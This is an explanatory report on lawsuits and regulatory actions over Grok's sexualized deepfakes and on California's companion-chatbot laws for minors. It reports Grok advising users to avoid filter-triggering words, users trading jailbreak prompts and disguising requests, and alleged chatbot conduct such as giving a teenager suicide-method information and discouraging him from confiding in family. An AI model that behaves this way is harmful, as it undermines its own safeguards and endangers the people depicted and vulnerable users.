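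WIRED found in June that Grok's own platform was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Hosting is a separate problem from generation because a picture made before the rules changed can stay online unless the company finds and deletes it.

Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, published his findings the same week. American Bazaar (2026) reported that he acknowledged xAI had restricted edits showing real people in revealing or inappropriate contexts. The company had also promised to monitor for problem content instead of waiting for complaints. Dufresne nevertheless concluded that X and xAI had not shown that their safeguards worked well enough, and he left the case unresolved.

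The newest and most serious claim comes from New Mexico's lawsuit of 1 December. According to MadRobot, the suit alleges that a user can reply to someone's photo on X with "@Grok put her in a transparent bikini" and get back a realistic nude, whatever the person's age. If that still happens, the rule of 14 January has failed on the account it was written for. But this is an allegation, and the quoted passage gives no date for any test.

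As of December 2026, the @Grok account officially refuses to put real people in revealing clothing, and xAI charges for most image generation. Adult content showing invented people still seems to be available. It is much less certain how reliably Grok follows the rules on real people, because nobody appears to have repeated the Reuters test since January.

### Real people, invented people and consent

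In February, Bonta said that xAI still permitted some sexualized content for paying subscribers. He could have meant images of fictional adults, of real adults who had consented, or of real adults who had not, which the law treats very differently.

| Adult in the image | xAI's stated position | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | Allowed in "spicy" mode | Generally legal |
| Real, with consent | Allowed in principle, but not as revealing edits by the @Grok account | Legal to publish with a signed agreement |
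| Real, nude, without consent | Banned | Illegal to publish |
| Real, in an opaque bikini, without consent | Banned on the @Grok account; blocked elsewhere on X only where illegal | No specific ban |

His saying that xAI "permits" something for subscribers slightly suggests a policy rather than a filter that sometimes fails, and xAI's policy openly allowed adult content. If he meant invented adults, his remark is accurate but describes a lawful product that his own letter did not tell xAI to withdraw. If he meant real people, his remark conflicts with xAI's claim that Grok would reject such requests, but the Reuters results, published two weeks before he spoke, would support him.

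xAI's position is weakest on consent. According to Baltimore's complaint, as reported by Insurance Journal, the company had promised to permit only consensual content. But X and xAI told the Canadian regulator that no version of Grok had a process for obtaining consent from the people in deepfakes. xAI therefore has to rely on whoever uploads the photo, and in the Reuters test Grok often complied even when the uploader said the person pictured had not consented.

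The rule for the @Grok account bans revealing edits of real people whether or not they agreed, so xAI does not have to guess who consented. xAI could have applied the same rule to the tab, the website and the app, though that would have blocked some legitimate uses, such as a model editing her own swimwear photos.

### What is known of xAI's reply to California

Neither side has published an answer to Bonta's letter, and it is unclear whether xAI met the 20 January deadline. The following week, Bonta's office told The Center Square (*California, Arizona launch investigations into Grok*) only that xAI knew of the investigation and that the office had been in touch with other states. By early February, the office was telling reporters that the investigation was "still very much underway".

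xAI must have responded in some form by 17 February, when Bonta told Reuters that discussions were continuing, but whatever it had told him by then had not satisfied him. In public, xAI sent journalists the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies" when they asked about the images.

Bonta did not explain how xAI had "deflected responsibility", but the company's answers to Canada's privacy regulator give a good idea of what he may have heard. X and xAI argued that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate", and that the user who types a request is the one using the pictured person's information. The regulator rejected this because the companies had built and hosted the tool and offered it commercially. Its privacy ruling does not bind a California court, but Bonta would make much the same argument.

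The Canadian case also suggests why xAI might struggle to give Bonta the confirmation he wanted. When the regulator asked for a breakdown of harmful images, X reported that it had removed 126 posts after complaints from Canadian users. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a breakdown for the website and app. Without one, xAI can describe its new filters but can hardly prove that the images have stopped.

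### The "bad actors" statement

xAI, by then called SpaceXSI, gave its fullest public defense when Virginia and Oregon sued in November. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", whether real or AI-generated, and said explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok either. It blamed "bad actors" for misusing the image tool and said it had promptly strengthened its safeguards in response. It also said that it takes action against abusers' accounts and notifies the police.

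The company has some evidence for this. Users did choose the photos and type the requests, and Virginia itself alleges that people openly traded "jailbreak" prompts, which are worded to get around a chatbot's limits. X and xAI told Canada that "adversarial users" had disguised their requests with innocent words such as "paint" and "floss". Those users were harder to stop than people who asked directly.

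But many people asked for the images directly. AI Forensics found that simple requests worked in December and January, and the Reuters reporters got their images after the new rules without hiding what they wanted. "Bad actors" may explain the requests, but not why Grok made the images when three competitors refused.

The word "promptly" is hard to defend. X and xAI told the Canadian regulator that they became aware of the problem on 28 December and began investigating that day. The restriction to paying users came 12 days after that date, and the rule on revealing clothing came 17 days after it. Conger and colleagues estimate that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualized images of women over nine days, all after the companies say they knew of the problem and before the first restriction. xAI arguably had months of warning too, because the @Grok account had been able to edit photos since about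 April 2025 and press reports of the abuse began in May.

Bonta's position is stronger on past conduct than on what Grok does now. The restrictions sharply reduced the number of public images, but California's Unfair Competition Law covers past violations. To show that xAI is still breaking the law, he would need recent images that meet the state's definitions of nudity or sexual conduct, but most later tests found images of people in revealing clothes.

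xAI has also taken its argument about users to court. On 14 July it sued a man named Terry Wayne Harwood, accusing him of using Grok to create CSAM, according to Maruf, in *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*. It was one of the first such lawsuits by a technology company against a user. The case supports xAI's claim that it pursues abusers, but it also carries a risk for the company. xAI alleges that Harwood turned ordinary photographs into sexually explicit images with Grok, so its own complaint is evidence that the safeguards could fail in the worst way.

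## Lawsuits and investigations over the same images outside California

Virginia and Oregon filed the first state lawsuits over the Grok images on 23 November 2026, ten months after Bonta opened his investigation. Both sued under consumer protection laws, arguing mainly that xAI and X misled people about Grok's safeguards. In some ways, this is easier to prove than that particular images were illegal.

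### The Virginia and Oregon complaints

Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, sued in the Circuit Court for the City of Richmond, and Oregon's, Dan Rayfield, sued in Multnomah County Circuit Court in Portland. Both complaints name SpaceX, X Corp. and two companies that used to have xAI in their names, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026).

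The two attorneys general, both Democrats, coordinated their cases and both hired the law firm of former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin. SpaceX had told investors in an October securities filing that Virginia was considering legal action, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Jones sued under the Virginia Consumer Protection Act. He alleges that the companies misrepresented which safeguards they had and how well they enforced them, and that they intentionally concealed risks. He also alleges that they let users make explicit deepfakes because they saw "a market opportunity for more profits" (complaint quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

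Rayfield's case, under Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act, is broader. He too alleges that the companies gave misleading assurances, but he also alleges that they failed to disclose significant defects they knew about. He further argues that releasing Grok with such weak safeguards was an "unconscionable" practice, regardless of what the companies had told people.

Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, lists the protections that Oregon considers standard in the industry and says Grok lacked:

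- adequate attempts to break the safeguards before release, known as red-teaming
- filters on both requests and finished images
- evaluations by independent outsiders
- effective monitoring of the tricks people use to get around restrictions

Oregon also cites reports to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs to collect suspected cases of online child exploitation. xAI and X Corp. together sent 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, an increase of 88%. The increase fits the state's account, but the reports cover all kinds of suspected child exploitation, and the number could also have risen because the companies started looking harder.

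Oregon's figure for how many of xAI's reports were usable is more damaging. xAI has sent the center more than 135,000 reports since 2025, but fewer than 13,500 were actionable at first, because the rest lacked information that investigators needed. In its lawsuit against Minnesota, xAI presented its reports as proof that it takes abuse seriously, and Oregon can now answer that most of them were initially of little use.

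In Virginia's own tests, investigators from Jones's office found that Grok moderated images inconsistently and would advise users to avoid the words that triggered its filters, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026). Popular AI reports that they got the inconsistent results shortly before the lawsuit, so these are some of the most recent evidence on how Grok behaves. The results are hard to compare with the Reuters test from January without the number of attempts and failures.

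Much of the remaining evidence in both complaints comes from journalists, according to Rankin. The states would need testimony or company records to prove the same facts at trial.

### What the states are asking for

Virginia wants up to $2,500 for each willful violation, restitution for consumers, the surrender of "ill-gotten gains" and an order to stop breaking the law. Oregon seeks a permanent injunction, the surrender of gains, attorney's fees and civil penalties, which can reach $25,000 per willful violation. The state has demanded a jury trial and puts its claim at more than $1 million.

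As in California, the total penalty depends on what counts as one violation. Oregon asks the court to count each misrepresentation, omission and unconscionable tactic separately. If both courts found 40 willful violations, the maximum penalty would be $100,000 in Virginia and $1 million in Oregon, both trivial sums for SpaceX.

The result would be very different if a court counted each consumer who received a misleading assurance as a separate violation. Virginia's cap per violation is the same as under California's UCL, so a million violations would again bring up to $2.5 billion in penalties. The audience was large enough for such a count. Oregon cites SpaceX filings that report about 550 million monthly users of X and Grok worldwide, about 117 million of whom had used Grok's AI features. But Oregon's proposed method doesn't specify whether one statement read by a million people is one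 misrepresentation or a million.

The injunction may matter more than the penalties unless a court counts violations by consumer. If the order only bans misleading statements, the companies could comply by promising less. Oregon's claim about unconscionable practices gives a better basis for an order that would change the product by setting standards for image editing.

### Why deception may be easier to prove

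Suppose a woman in Virginia reads X's 14 January announcement that it has stopped the Grok account from putting real people in bikinis, and she leaves her holiday photos on X. The next day, a stranger uses the Grok website to put her in an opaque bikini and posts the result.

California's laws on intimate images probably wouldn't cover that picture. In a deception case, the court would ask whether the announcement misled ordinary users about what Grok could still do, regardless of whether the picture was legal.

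The state needs to know what the companies told the public and how Grok worked at the time. A few dozen careful tests could be enough to establish how Grok worked. The state also doesn't have to identify the people in thousands of images, establish their ages or show that they did not consent, or prove that someone at xAI knew about a particular picture.

Section 230 is a weaker defense against this kind of claim, because xAI and X wrote their own safety policies and announcements. The free speech defense is weaker too, since the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial statements.

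A ruling from the same Richmond court supports Jones on both points. His predecessor, Jason Miyares, had sued TikTok under the same Virginia act, and the court refused to dismiss any part of the case. It held that neither Section 230, the First Amendment nor federal preemption barred the claims, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office (*Richmond City Circuit Court Rejects TikTok's Request to Dismiss Case*). The ruling came before trial, and another judge could see the Grok case differently, but it is about as good a precedent as Jones could hope for at this stage.

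Oregon's claim about unconscionable practices lacks some of these advantages because it is based on the decision to release the tool. The companies can argue that the state is blaming them for what users did with it.

### What the states still have to prove

The states first need statements specific enough to be false. Oregon relies partly on X's "zero tolerance" policy toward child sexual exploitation. The companies could say that the policy describes how they treat such material when they find it, and that no reasonable person would read it as a guarantee that none will appear. A claim that they installed a particular block is much easier to test.

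The January announcement was specific but covered only the @Grok account. Jones calls the companies' January statements "false, deceptive or misleading" and points out that people could still make the images in the standalone app and on the website. xAI can reply that it never said otherwise. The state's case is then that the announcement was misleading even if it was literally true. That seems plausible, since few users would have known that Grok came in several versions with different rules.

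Musk made a broader claim the same evening. He wrote that Grok was "supposed" to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, "not real ones", if the user had enabled adult content. The claim covers every version, but "supposed" describes only how Grok was meant to behave. In the November statement, X's safety team likewise said that Grok's protections "are designed to refuse" requests for explicit images of real people. The team also said that classifiers check every prompt and every output, a factual claim that the states could test against company records.

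Another difficulty is that Grok posted most of the images in late December and early January, before the announcement of 14 January. For that period, the states have to rely on older, vaguer policies and marketing, or on what the companies failed to disclose. xAI could also argue that nobody expected a strict product, because it had openly sold Grok as "spicy", though customers who expect adult content don't necessarily expect strangers to be able to undress them in images.

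The Virginia act applies to consumer transactions, and most people use X for free, but the case against TikTok, which is also free, is going ahead. The penalties that both states want require willful violations, so an honest mistake about how well a filter worked would not be enough.

The theory also doesn't fully match the harm. The Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* describes the case as one for the "millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X". A woman whose photo a friend posted may never have had an account. The images hurt her, but X did not deceive her, so restitution for consumers would probably leave her with nothing, and she would have to bring her own lawsuit.

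### The Tennessee class action and other private lawsuits

Claims Journal reports that more than a dozen lawsuits are pending from people who say Grok generated sexual images of them as adults or minors. Three Tennessee teenagers sued in federal court in California on 16 March 2026. They want to represent everyone in a similar position and are asking for damages and an immediate order to stop Grok from producing such images.

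The teenagers say someone altered ordinary pictures of them without their knowledge. One plaintiff's pictures included photos from her high school yearbook and a homecoming event, and the sexual versions then circulated online. Barmann's site, SFist, described the tools in March as third-party apps powered by Grok. If that is right, the case tests whether xAI is responsible when another company builds a product on its model. That question is harder than the one about pictures the @Grok account posted itself, because xAI would be less directly involved in the harm and its filters on X would have played no part.

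As of early December, there appears to be no public ruling on the teenagers' claims. The strengths and weaknesses of their case are the reverse of Virginia's. The teenagers can identify the images, the victims and the harm, and any damages would go to them, but they have to directly address Section 230 and the question of who created the pictures.

Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January. In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato sued on 3 June for misuse of private information, after Grok users made sexualized images of her. xAI responds that obviously fictitious AI content cannot breach anyone's right to privacy. That defense is hard to reconcile with the company's November statement that explicit images of real people without their consent have no place in Grok.

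### Other attorneys general and the city of Baltimore

On 23 January, a week after Bonta's cease-and-desist letter, 35 attorneys general wrote jointly to xAI, led by those of Connecticut, North Carolina, Utah and Pennsylvania. The attorneys general acknowledged that other AI platforms had similar problems and that third parties were involved, but said Grok "merits special attention", according to *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye.

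The letter demanded that xAI explain how it would:

1. make Grok incapable of producing non-consensual sexual images
2. remove the images that already existed
3. act against the users who had made them
4. let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content

The fourth demand went further than Bonta's letter, which focused on illegal images and did not ask for an opt-out. It would also have protected people from degrading but legal edits. The attorneys general accepted that xAI's recent changes seemed to have reduced the number of sexualized images, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice, but they wanted proof that the changes worked. They also reminded the company that the federal Take It Down Act would soon require it to remove such images when the people in them asked. That requirement became enforceable in May 2026.

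The letter had no legal force, and xAI does not seem to have published a reply. Arizona announced its own investigation in January. New Mexico sued on 1 December and named Musk personally, unlike Virginia and Oregon.

Baltimore sued on 24 March, before any state did, under its own Consumer Protection Ordinance (City of Baltimore, 2026). It argued that Grok exposed residents to sexual images and put them at risk of having their photos altered. Ben Yelin of the University of Maryland told Technical.ly that cities often do better when they sue under state consumer law than under local rules alone. As states, Virginia and Oregon don't have to rely on local rules.

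Jones told Reuters that attorneys general had "stepped into the breach" because the federal government had not acted. That fairly describes how the American cases developed, but relying on attorneys general also means that the same company faces different laws, penalties and judges over the same images.

### Regulators in the Philippines, Britain and Ireland

Governments abroad moved faster, and some had powers that no American attorney general has. In the Philippines, the Department of Information and Communications Technology blocked Grok on 16 January, citing the country's laws on child pornography and cybercrime. It lifted the block five days later, after xAI committed to removing certain tools.

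Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X added safeguards, and Indonesia did so on 1 February.

The blocks gave xAI a reason to negotiate quickly. Japan had less success with a written request for improvements on 9 January. X had still not replied a week later, and Japan's AI Promotion Act has no penalties. But it is hard to say how much the blocks changed Grok. Rankin presents the limit to paying users as a response to the foreign bans and investigations, but that limit began on 9 January, the day before the first ban. The rule on revealing clothing came after the first ban, but on the same day Bonta announced his investigation, so pressure from several governments could explain it. A block also cuts off everyone who uses the chatbot for something else, and a government loses most of its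 leverage once it lifts the block.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January, received a response, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can require platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and protect users from it. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases ask a court to restrict access to the service. Ofcom appears not to have issued a final decision by early December.

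Ireland's Data Protection Commission began investigating X in February under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It is examining, among other things, whether X had a lawful basis for using people's data, built privacy into the product and assessed the risks in advance. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide turnover, or €20 million if that is higher. This investigation also seems unfinished.

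Privacy law, like a deception claim, has the advantage that the Irish regulator doesn't have to decide where sexual content begins. A recognizable photo of a person is personal data whether she is nude, in a bikini or fully dressed. The regulator can also check company documents to see whether X assessed the risks before launch. The Canadian privacy commissioner used similar reasoning in his findings against the companies.

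The European Commission announced a separate investigation in late January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

French prosecutors have gone furthest in collecting evidence. On 3 February a cybercrime unit searched X's Paris offices with Europol, the EU's police agency. The investigation began with suspected abuse of algorithms and data extraction and later expanded to Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. Prosecutors summoned Musk to a hearing on 20 April. He did not attend, and they said his absence would not stop the investigation.

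### How these actions compare with California's

| Action | Legal basis | Target | Remedy sought or available | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Laws on intimate images and CSAM; Unfair Competition Law | xAI | Letter: stop and preserve evidence. Lawsuit: penalties, injunction, surrender of profits | Investigation; no public result |
| Virginia | Consumer Protection Act | SpaceX, X Corp. and two xAI companies | Up to $2,500 per willful violation, restitution, surrender of gains, injunction | Lawsuit filed 23 November |
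| Oregon | Unlawful Trade Practices Act | The same four companies | Up to $25,000 per willful violation, surrender of gains, injunction | Lawsuit filed 23 November |
| 35 attorneys general | None; joint letter | xAI | Explanation of planned safeguards, removals and user controls | Letter sent 23 January; no public reply found |
| Tennessee teenagers | Private class action | xAI | Damages and a ban on such images | Filed 16 March; no ruling on the claims found |
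| Philippines | Child pornography and cybercrime laws | Grok | Blocking | Block lifted 21 January after commitments from xAI |
| Britain (Ofcom) | Online Safety Act | X | Fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue; court-ordered restrictions | Investigation opened 12 January; no decision found |
| Ireland | GDPR | X | Fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover; orders to change data use | Investigation opened in February; no decision found |

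## Chatbots that sexualize minors or give suicide instructions

Bonta told Reuters in February 2026 that it was unacceptable for chatbots to have sexually explicit conversations with young people or tell them how to kill themselves. His November 2025 press release, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, had already listed chatbots that "take part in sexual roleplay with children" among the risks of AI. But some of what he called unacceptable in February was still legal. California's first law on companion chatbots was seven weeks old at the time and had large gaps. The legislature passed a much stricter law in August 2026, but most of its rules don't start until July 2027.

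### The Meta rules, the Raine lawsuit and the 2025 letters

In August 2025 Reuters revealed that internal rules at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, allowed its chatbots to have "romantic" or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. Within weeks, Bonta warned 12 of the largest AI companies that they have a legal responsibility to children as consumers. Illinois attorney general Kwame Raoul co-led a coalition that made the same complaint to the industry. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), Raoul and others wrote again in 2025 about "sycophantic and delusional" answers, which flatter users or reinforce false beliefs.

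Also in August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide in April after many conversations about it with ChatGPT. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They argue that ChatGPT was a defective product and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers.

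OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It says he got around its safeguards, in breach of its terms of use, and that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's and OpenAI's accounts of the conversations could both be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and still answer the next question. Politicians often state the family's allegations as fact. The California Senate press release *A Victory for Children*, by three legislators, says his death followed "coaching by ChatGPT".

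Bonta and Delaware attorney general Kathy Jennings were both reviewing OpenAI's restructuring when they met the company to discuss the death and other reports about children. In September Bonta told OpenAI he had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's effect on children and teenagers, according to *California governor signs law to protect kids*, an Associated Press report published by The Answer Detroit.

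Bonta's tone soon softened. On 23 September he said he was "encouraged" by a recent talk with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and by the company's actions since the lawsuit. He also called OpenAI responsive to his concerns, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI had announced parental controls earlier that month. Bonta's praise for the company's attitude and first steps was not a finding that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers.

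### What Senate Bill 243 requires

Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), by state senator Steve Padilla, took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It must also be able to sustain a relationship across several interactions. The law excludes:

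- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations or technical help
- video game characters that can discuss only the game
- simple voice-controlled speakers that don't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response

Sources disagree about whether this covers general-purpose assistants. CalMatters (2025) treated ChatGPT as covered. Before the bill became law, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that it could reach business chatbots that people can also use for companionship. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that advocates found the definition vague and likely to invite disputes. CalMatters is probably right about ChatGPT, because the test is what a chatbot can do, regardless of its intended purpose, and people don't use ChatGPT "only" for work.

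The law gives the chatbot's operator, the company that offers it, two main duties toward all users. The operator must tell them that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would take it for a human. It must also have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and publish the details. The protocol must include referrals to a crisis service for users who express suicidal thoughts.

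An operator that *knows* a user is under 18 must also:

- disclose that the user is talking to AI
- remind the user at least every three hours to take a break
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct"

From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Their reports must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols, without personal information about users. The office will publish the data. The figures will be hard to compare between companies, because a high number could mean that a chatbot attracts many users in distress or that it is good at detecting them.

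SB 243 gives the attorney general no specific power to enforce it. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Bonta can probably still sue over violations under the UCL, since SB 243 leaves other remedies intact.

The child safety groups Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction withdrew their support after legislators weakened the bill, according to Tech Policy Press. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called it "basically a Nothing Burger". The head of Headspace, which has its own mental health chatbot, told Axios that the law struck a "reasonable balance".

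### Newsom's veto of AB 1064

Those groups preferred Assembly Bill 1064 (AB 1064), by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Bonta endorsed it on 12 September 2025, saying that children should not be "test subjects". The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have banned offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behavior, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit interactions with the child. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

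Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025, the day he signed SB 243. In his veto message, he supported the goal but wrote that the restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether. He also argued that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely.

His objection rested on the words "foreseeably capable". Every developer knows that a large language model can produce almost any text if a user tries hard enough, so even a company that had blocked 99.9% of harmful conversations could foresee that some would get through. Its only safe course might have been to exclude everyone under 18. Supporters could reply that a court would read the phrase more sensibly, and that the legislature had already narrowed the bill to companion chatbots and the worst behavior. But few companies would want to risk $25,000 per violation to find out how a court would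 read it.

Industry groups had lobbied against the bill, saying it would take away useful tools such as AI tutors. Bauer-Kahan said she was "sorely disappointed to see Governor Newsom side with Big Tech", as Tech Policy Press reported.

A week after the veto, Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure for 2026 that reused much of the bill's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. There is no sign that Californians voted on it. Padilla proposed SB 300, another amendment to SB 243. LegiScan's *CA SB300* records a 38–0 Senate vote in January 2026 and an Assembly committee's approval in July, but the bill's final outcome is unclear.

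### Adam's Law

The legislature eventually settled on SB 1119, which Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote together and named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. OpenAI supported it, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

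Adam's Law regulates how chatbots treat children, whereas AB 1064 would have banned some chatbots for them. An operator must take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behavior toward users under 18, so a single bad conversation isn't automatically a violation. The behaviors listed in the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), include encouraging self-harm, engaging with obscene material, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, flattering the child excessively and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

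Only a parent can change the default settings for a child's account. These settings turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours per day.

When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the law requires it either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line. Lecher wrote that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat, which slightly overstates the requirement. The operator can't notify the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. If it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed or died because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant chats for at least three years.

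Bonta's office gets a much larger role than under SB 243. It can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one, compared with $25,000 per child under AB 1064. It can also ask for an injunction. Local prosecutors can seek penalties but not injunctions. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue for damages and an injunction.

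By 2028 the office must also set up a way for the public to report incidents. Operators must get an independent child safety audit by 2029 and then every two years. They must send a summary to the attorney general, who can obtain the full report "for cause". But companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. That probably exempts many specialist companion apps, which may be riskier for children than the largest companies' chatbots.

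Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors. The deletion has no delayed start, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacement rules don't start until 1 July. Unless another law fills the gap, California will have no chatbot-specific rule against sexual content for minors during those six months. The suicide protocol remains in force throughout.

### Two examples of the gap between unacceptable and illegal

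Suppose a 15-year-old asks a general-purpose chatbot about suicide, and it gives him dangerous information along with a crisis line number. The Raines say something close to this happened.

If the product counts as a companion chatbot under SB 243, its operator must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The only measure the law specifically names for that protocol is giving users a crisis number. A single bad answer doesn't prove that the operator had no protocol, so a prosecutor would want many similar failures, or company records showing that the operator wrote a protocol but didn't follow it.

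California also makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. A chatbot can't form criminal intent, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at the company had it. Bonta would have a stronger case under the UCL than under criminal law if the company had advertised the chatbot as safe for teenagers. The family could sue over a defective product, as the Raines did.

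Adam's Law will help from July 2027, though perhaps less than readers would expect from its name. It requires measures against "encouraging" self-harm and a protocol against statements that promote it. A company could argue that a factual answer neither encourages nor promotes self-harm. The state would reply that giving detailed instructions to a child who has just expressed suicidal thoughts is encouragement, whatever the tone. The state's reading seems better, but no court has tested it.

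If a companion chatbot takes part in a written sexual role-play with a 14-year-old who gave his real age when he signed up, SB 243 hardly covers it. The operator knows the user's age, but the law restricts only explicit images and direct statements that the child should engage in sexual conduct. A role-play in which the chatbot only narrates a scene may contain neither. If the child had lied about his age, the operator might have had no duty at all. California's laws on child sexual abuse material don't help much either, since they mainly concern images.

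Bonta could still call the practice unfair under the UCL, and the harm to a child would easily outweigh any business reason for it. Adam's Law makes this case much easier, because an operator that allows child users will need measures against even simulated romantic interest.

| Period | Chatbot gives a teenager dangerous information about suicide | Companion chatbot has a written sexual role-play with a 14-year-old |
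|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Operator needs a protocol, but one failure may not break the law | Probably no specific ban |
| January–June 2027 | Same | No chatbot-specific rule on sexual content |
| From July 2027 | Operator needs measures against encouraging self-harm; unclear for factual answers | Operator needs measures against romantic or obscene interactions |

In February, Bonta had a strong moral argument in both cases but would have needed the broader and less predictable parts of the UCL to win either one.

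### Objections to the new rules

One objection to these rules is that they violate free speech. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, so a state can't restrict whatever it thinks is bad for children. But the court has long allowed states to keep sexual material from minors, and in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check ages. The rules on sexual conversations are therefore fairly safe from a free speech challenge. The rules against flattery, or against a chatbot claiming to have feelings, are harder to defend because they restrict speech that is neither sexual nor obviously dangerous.

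Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept Character.AI's argument that it does, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

A second objection is that protecting children means checking everyone's age. Adam's Law tries to limit this by relying on an age bracket that the phone's operating system or app store sends to the app, so each chatbot company doesn't have to collect identity documents. A company can also skip the check and give every user most of the child protections. A child may still be able to enter a false birth date. Stricter checks would catch more children but would require more personal data from adults.

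The strongest objection is that some teenagers would lose something useful. Opponents of AB 1064 mentioned tutoring systems and programs that detect early signs of dyslexia. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said a separate 2026 law on social media would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". A teenager who has nobody but a chatbot to ask about abuse at home could also be cut off from help.

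Adam's Law expressly lets chatbots give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. But the ban on encouraging emotional reliance will make companies cautious, and the one-hour limit has no express exception for a child in crisis. Companies might therefore end difficult conversations early. That could help or hurt, depending on how many of those children then talk to a person, and there is little evidence on this.

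### The sale of Character.AI

In November 2026 Bonta joined a dispute over children's past conversations with chatbots. Two former Google researchers founded Character.AI, a platform where people create chatbot characters and talk to them, in 2021. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with one of its characters. In 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026). It settled several lawsuits over teenagers' self-harm and suicide in early 2026, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026).

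Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims against them, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In such a sale, the buyer tries to take over the business without the seller's past liabilities. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft sale contract left out all nine conditions that thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set for protecting user data.

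On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, to make the opening bid of $10 million in cash. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

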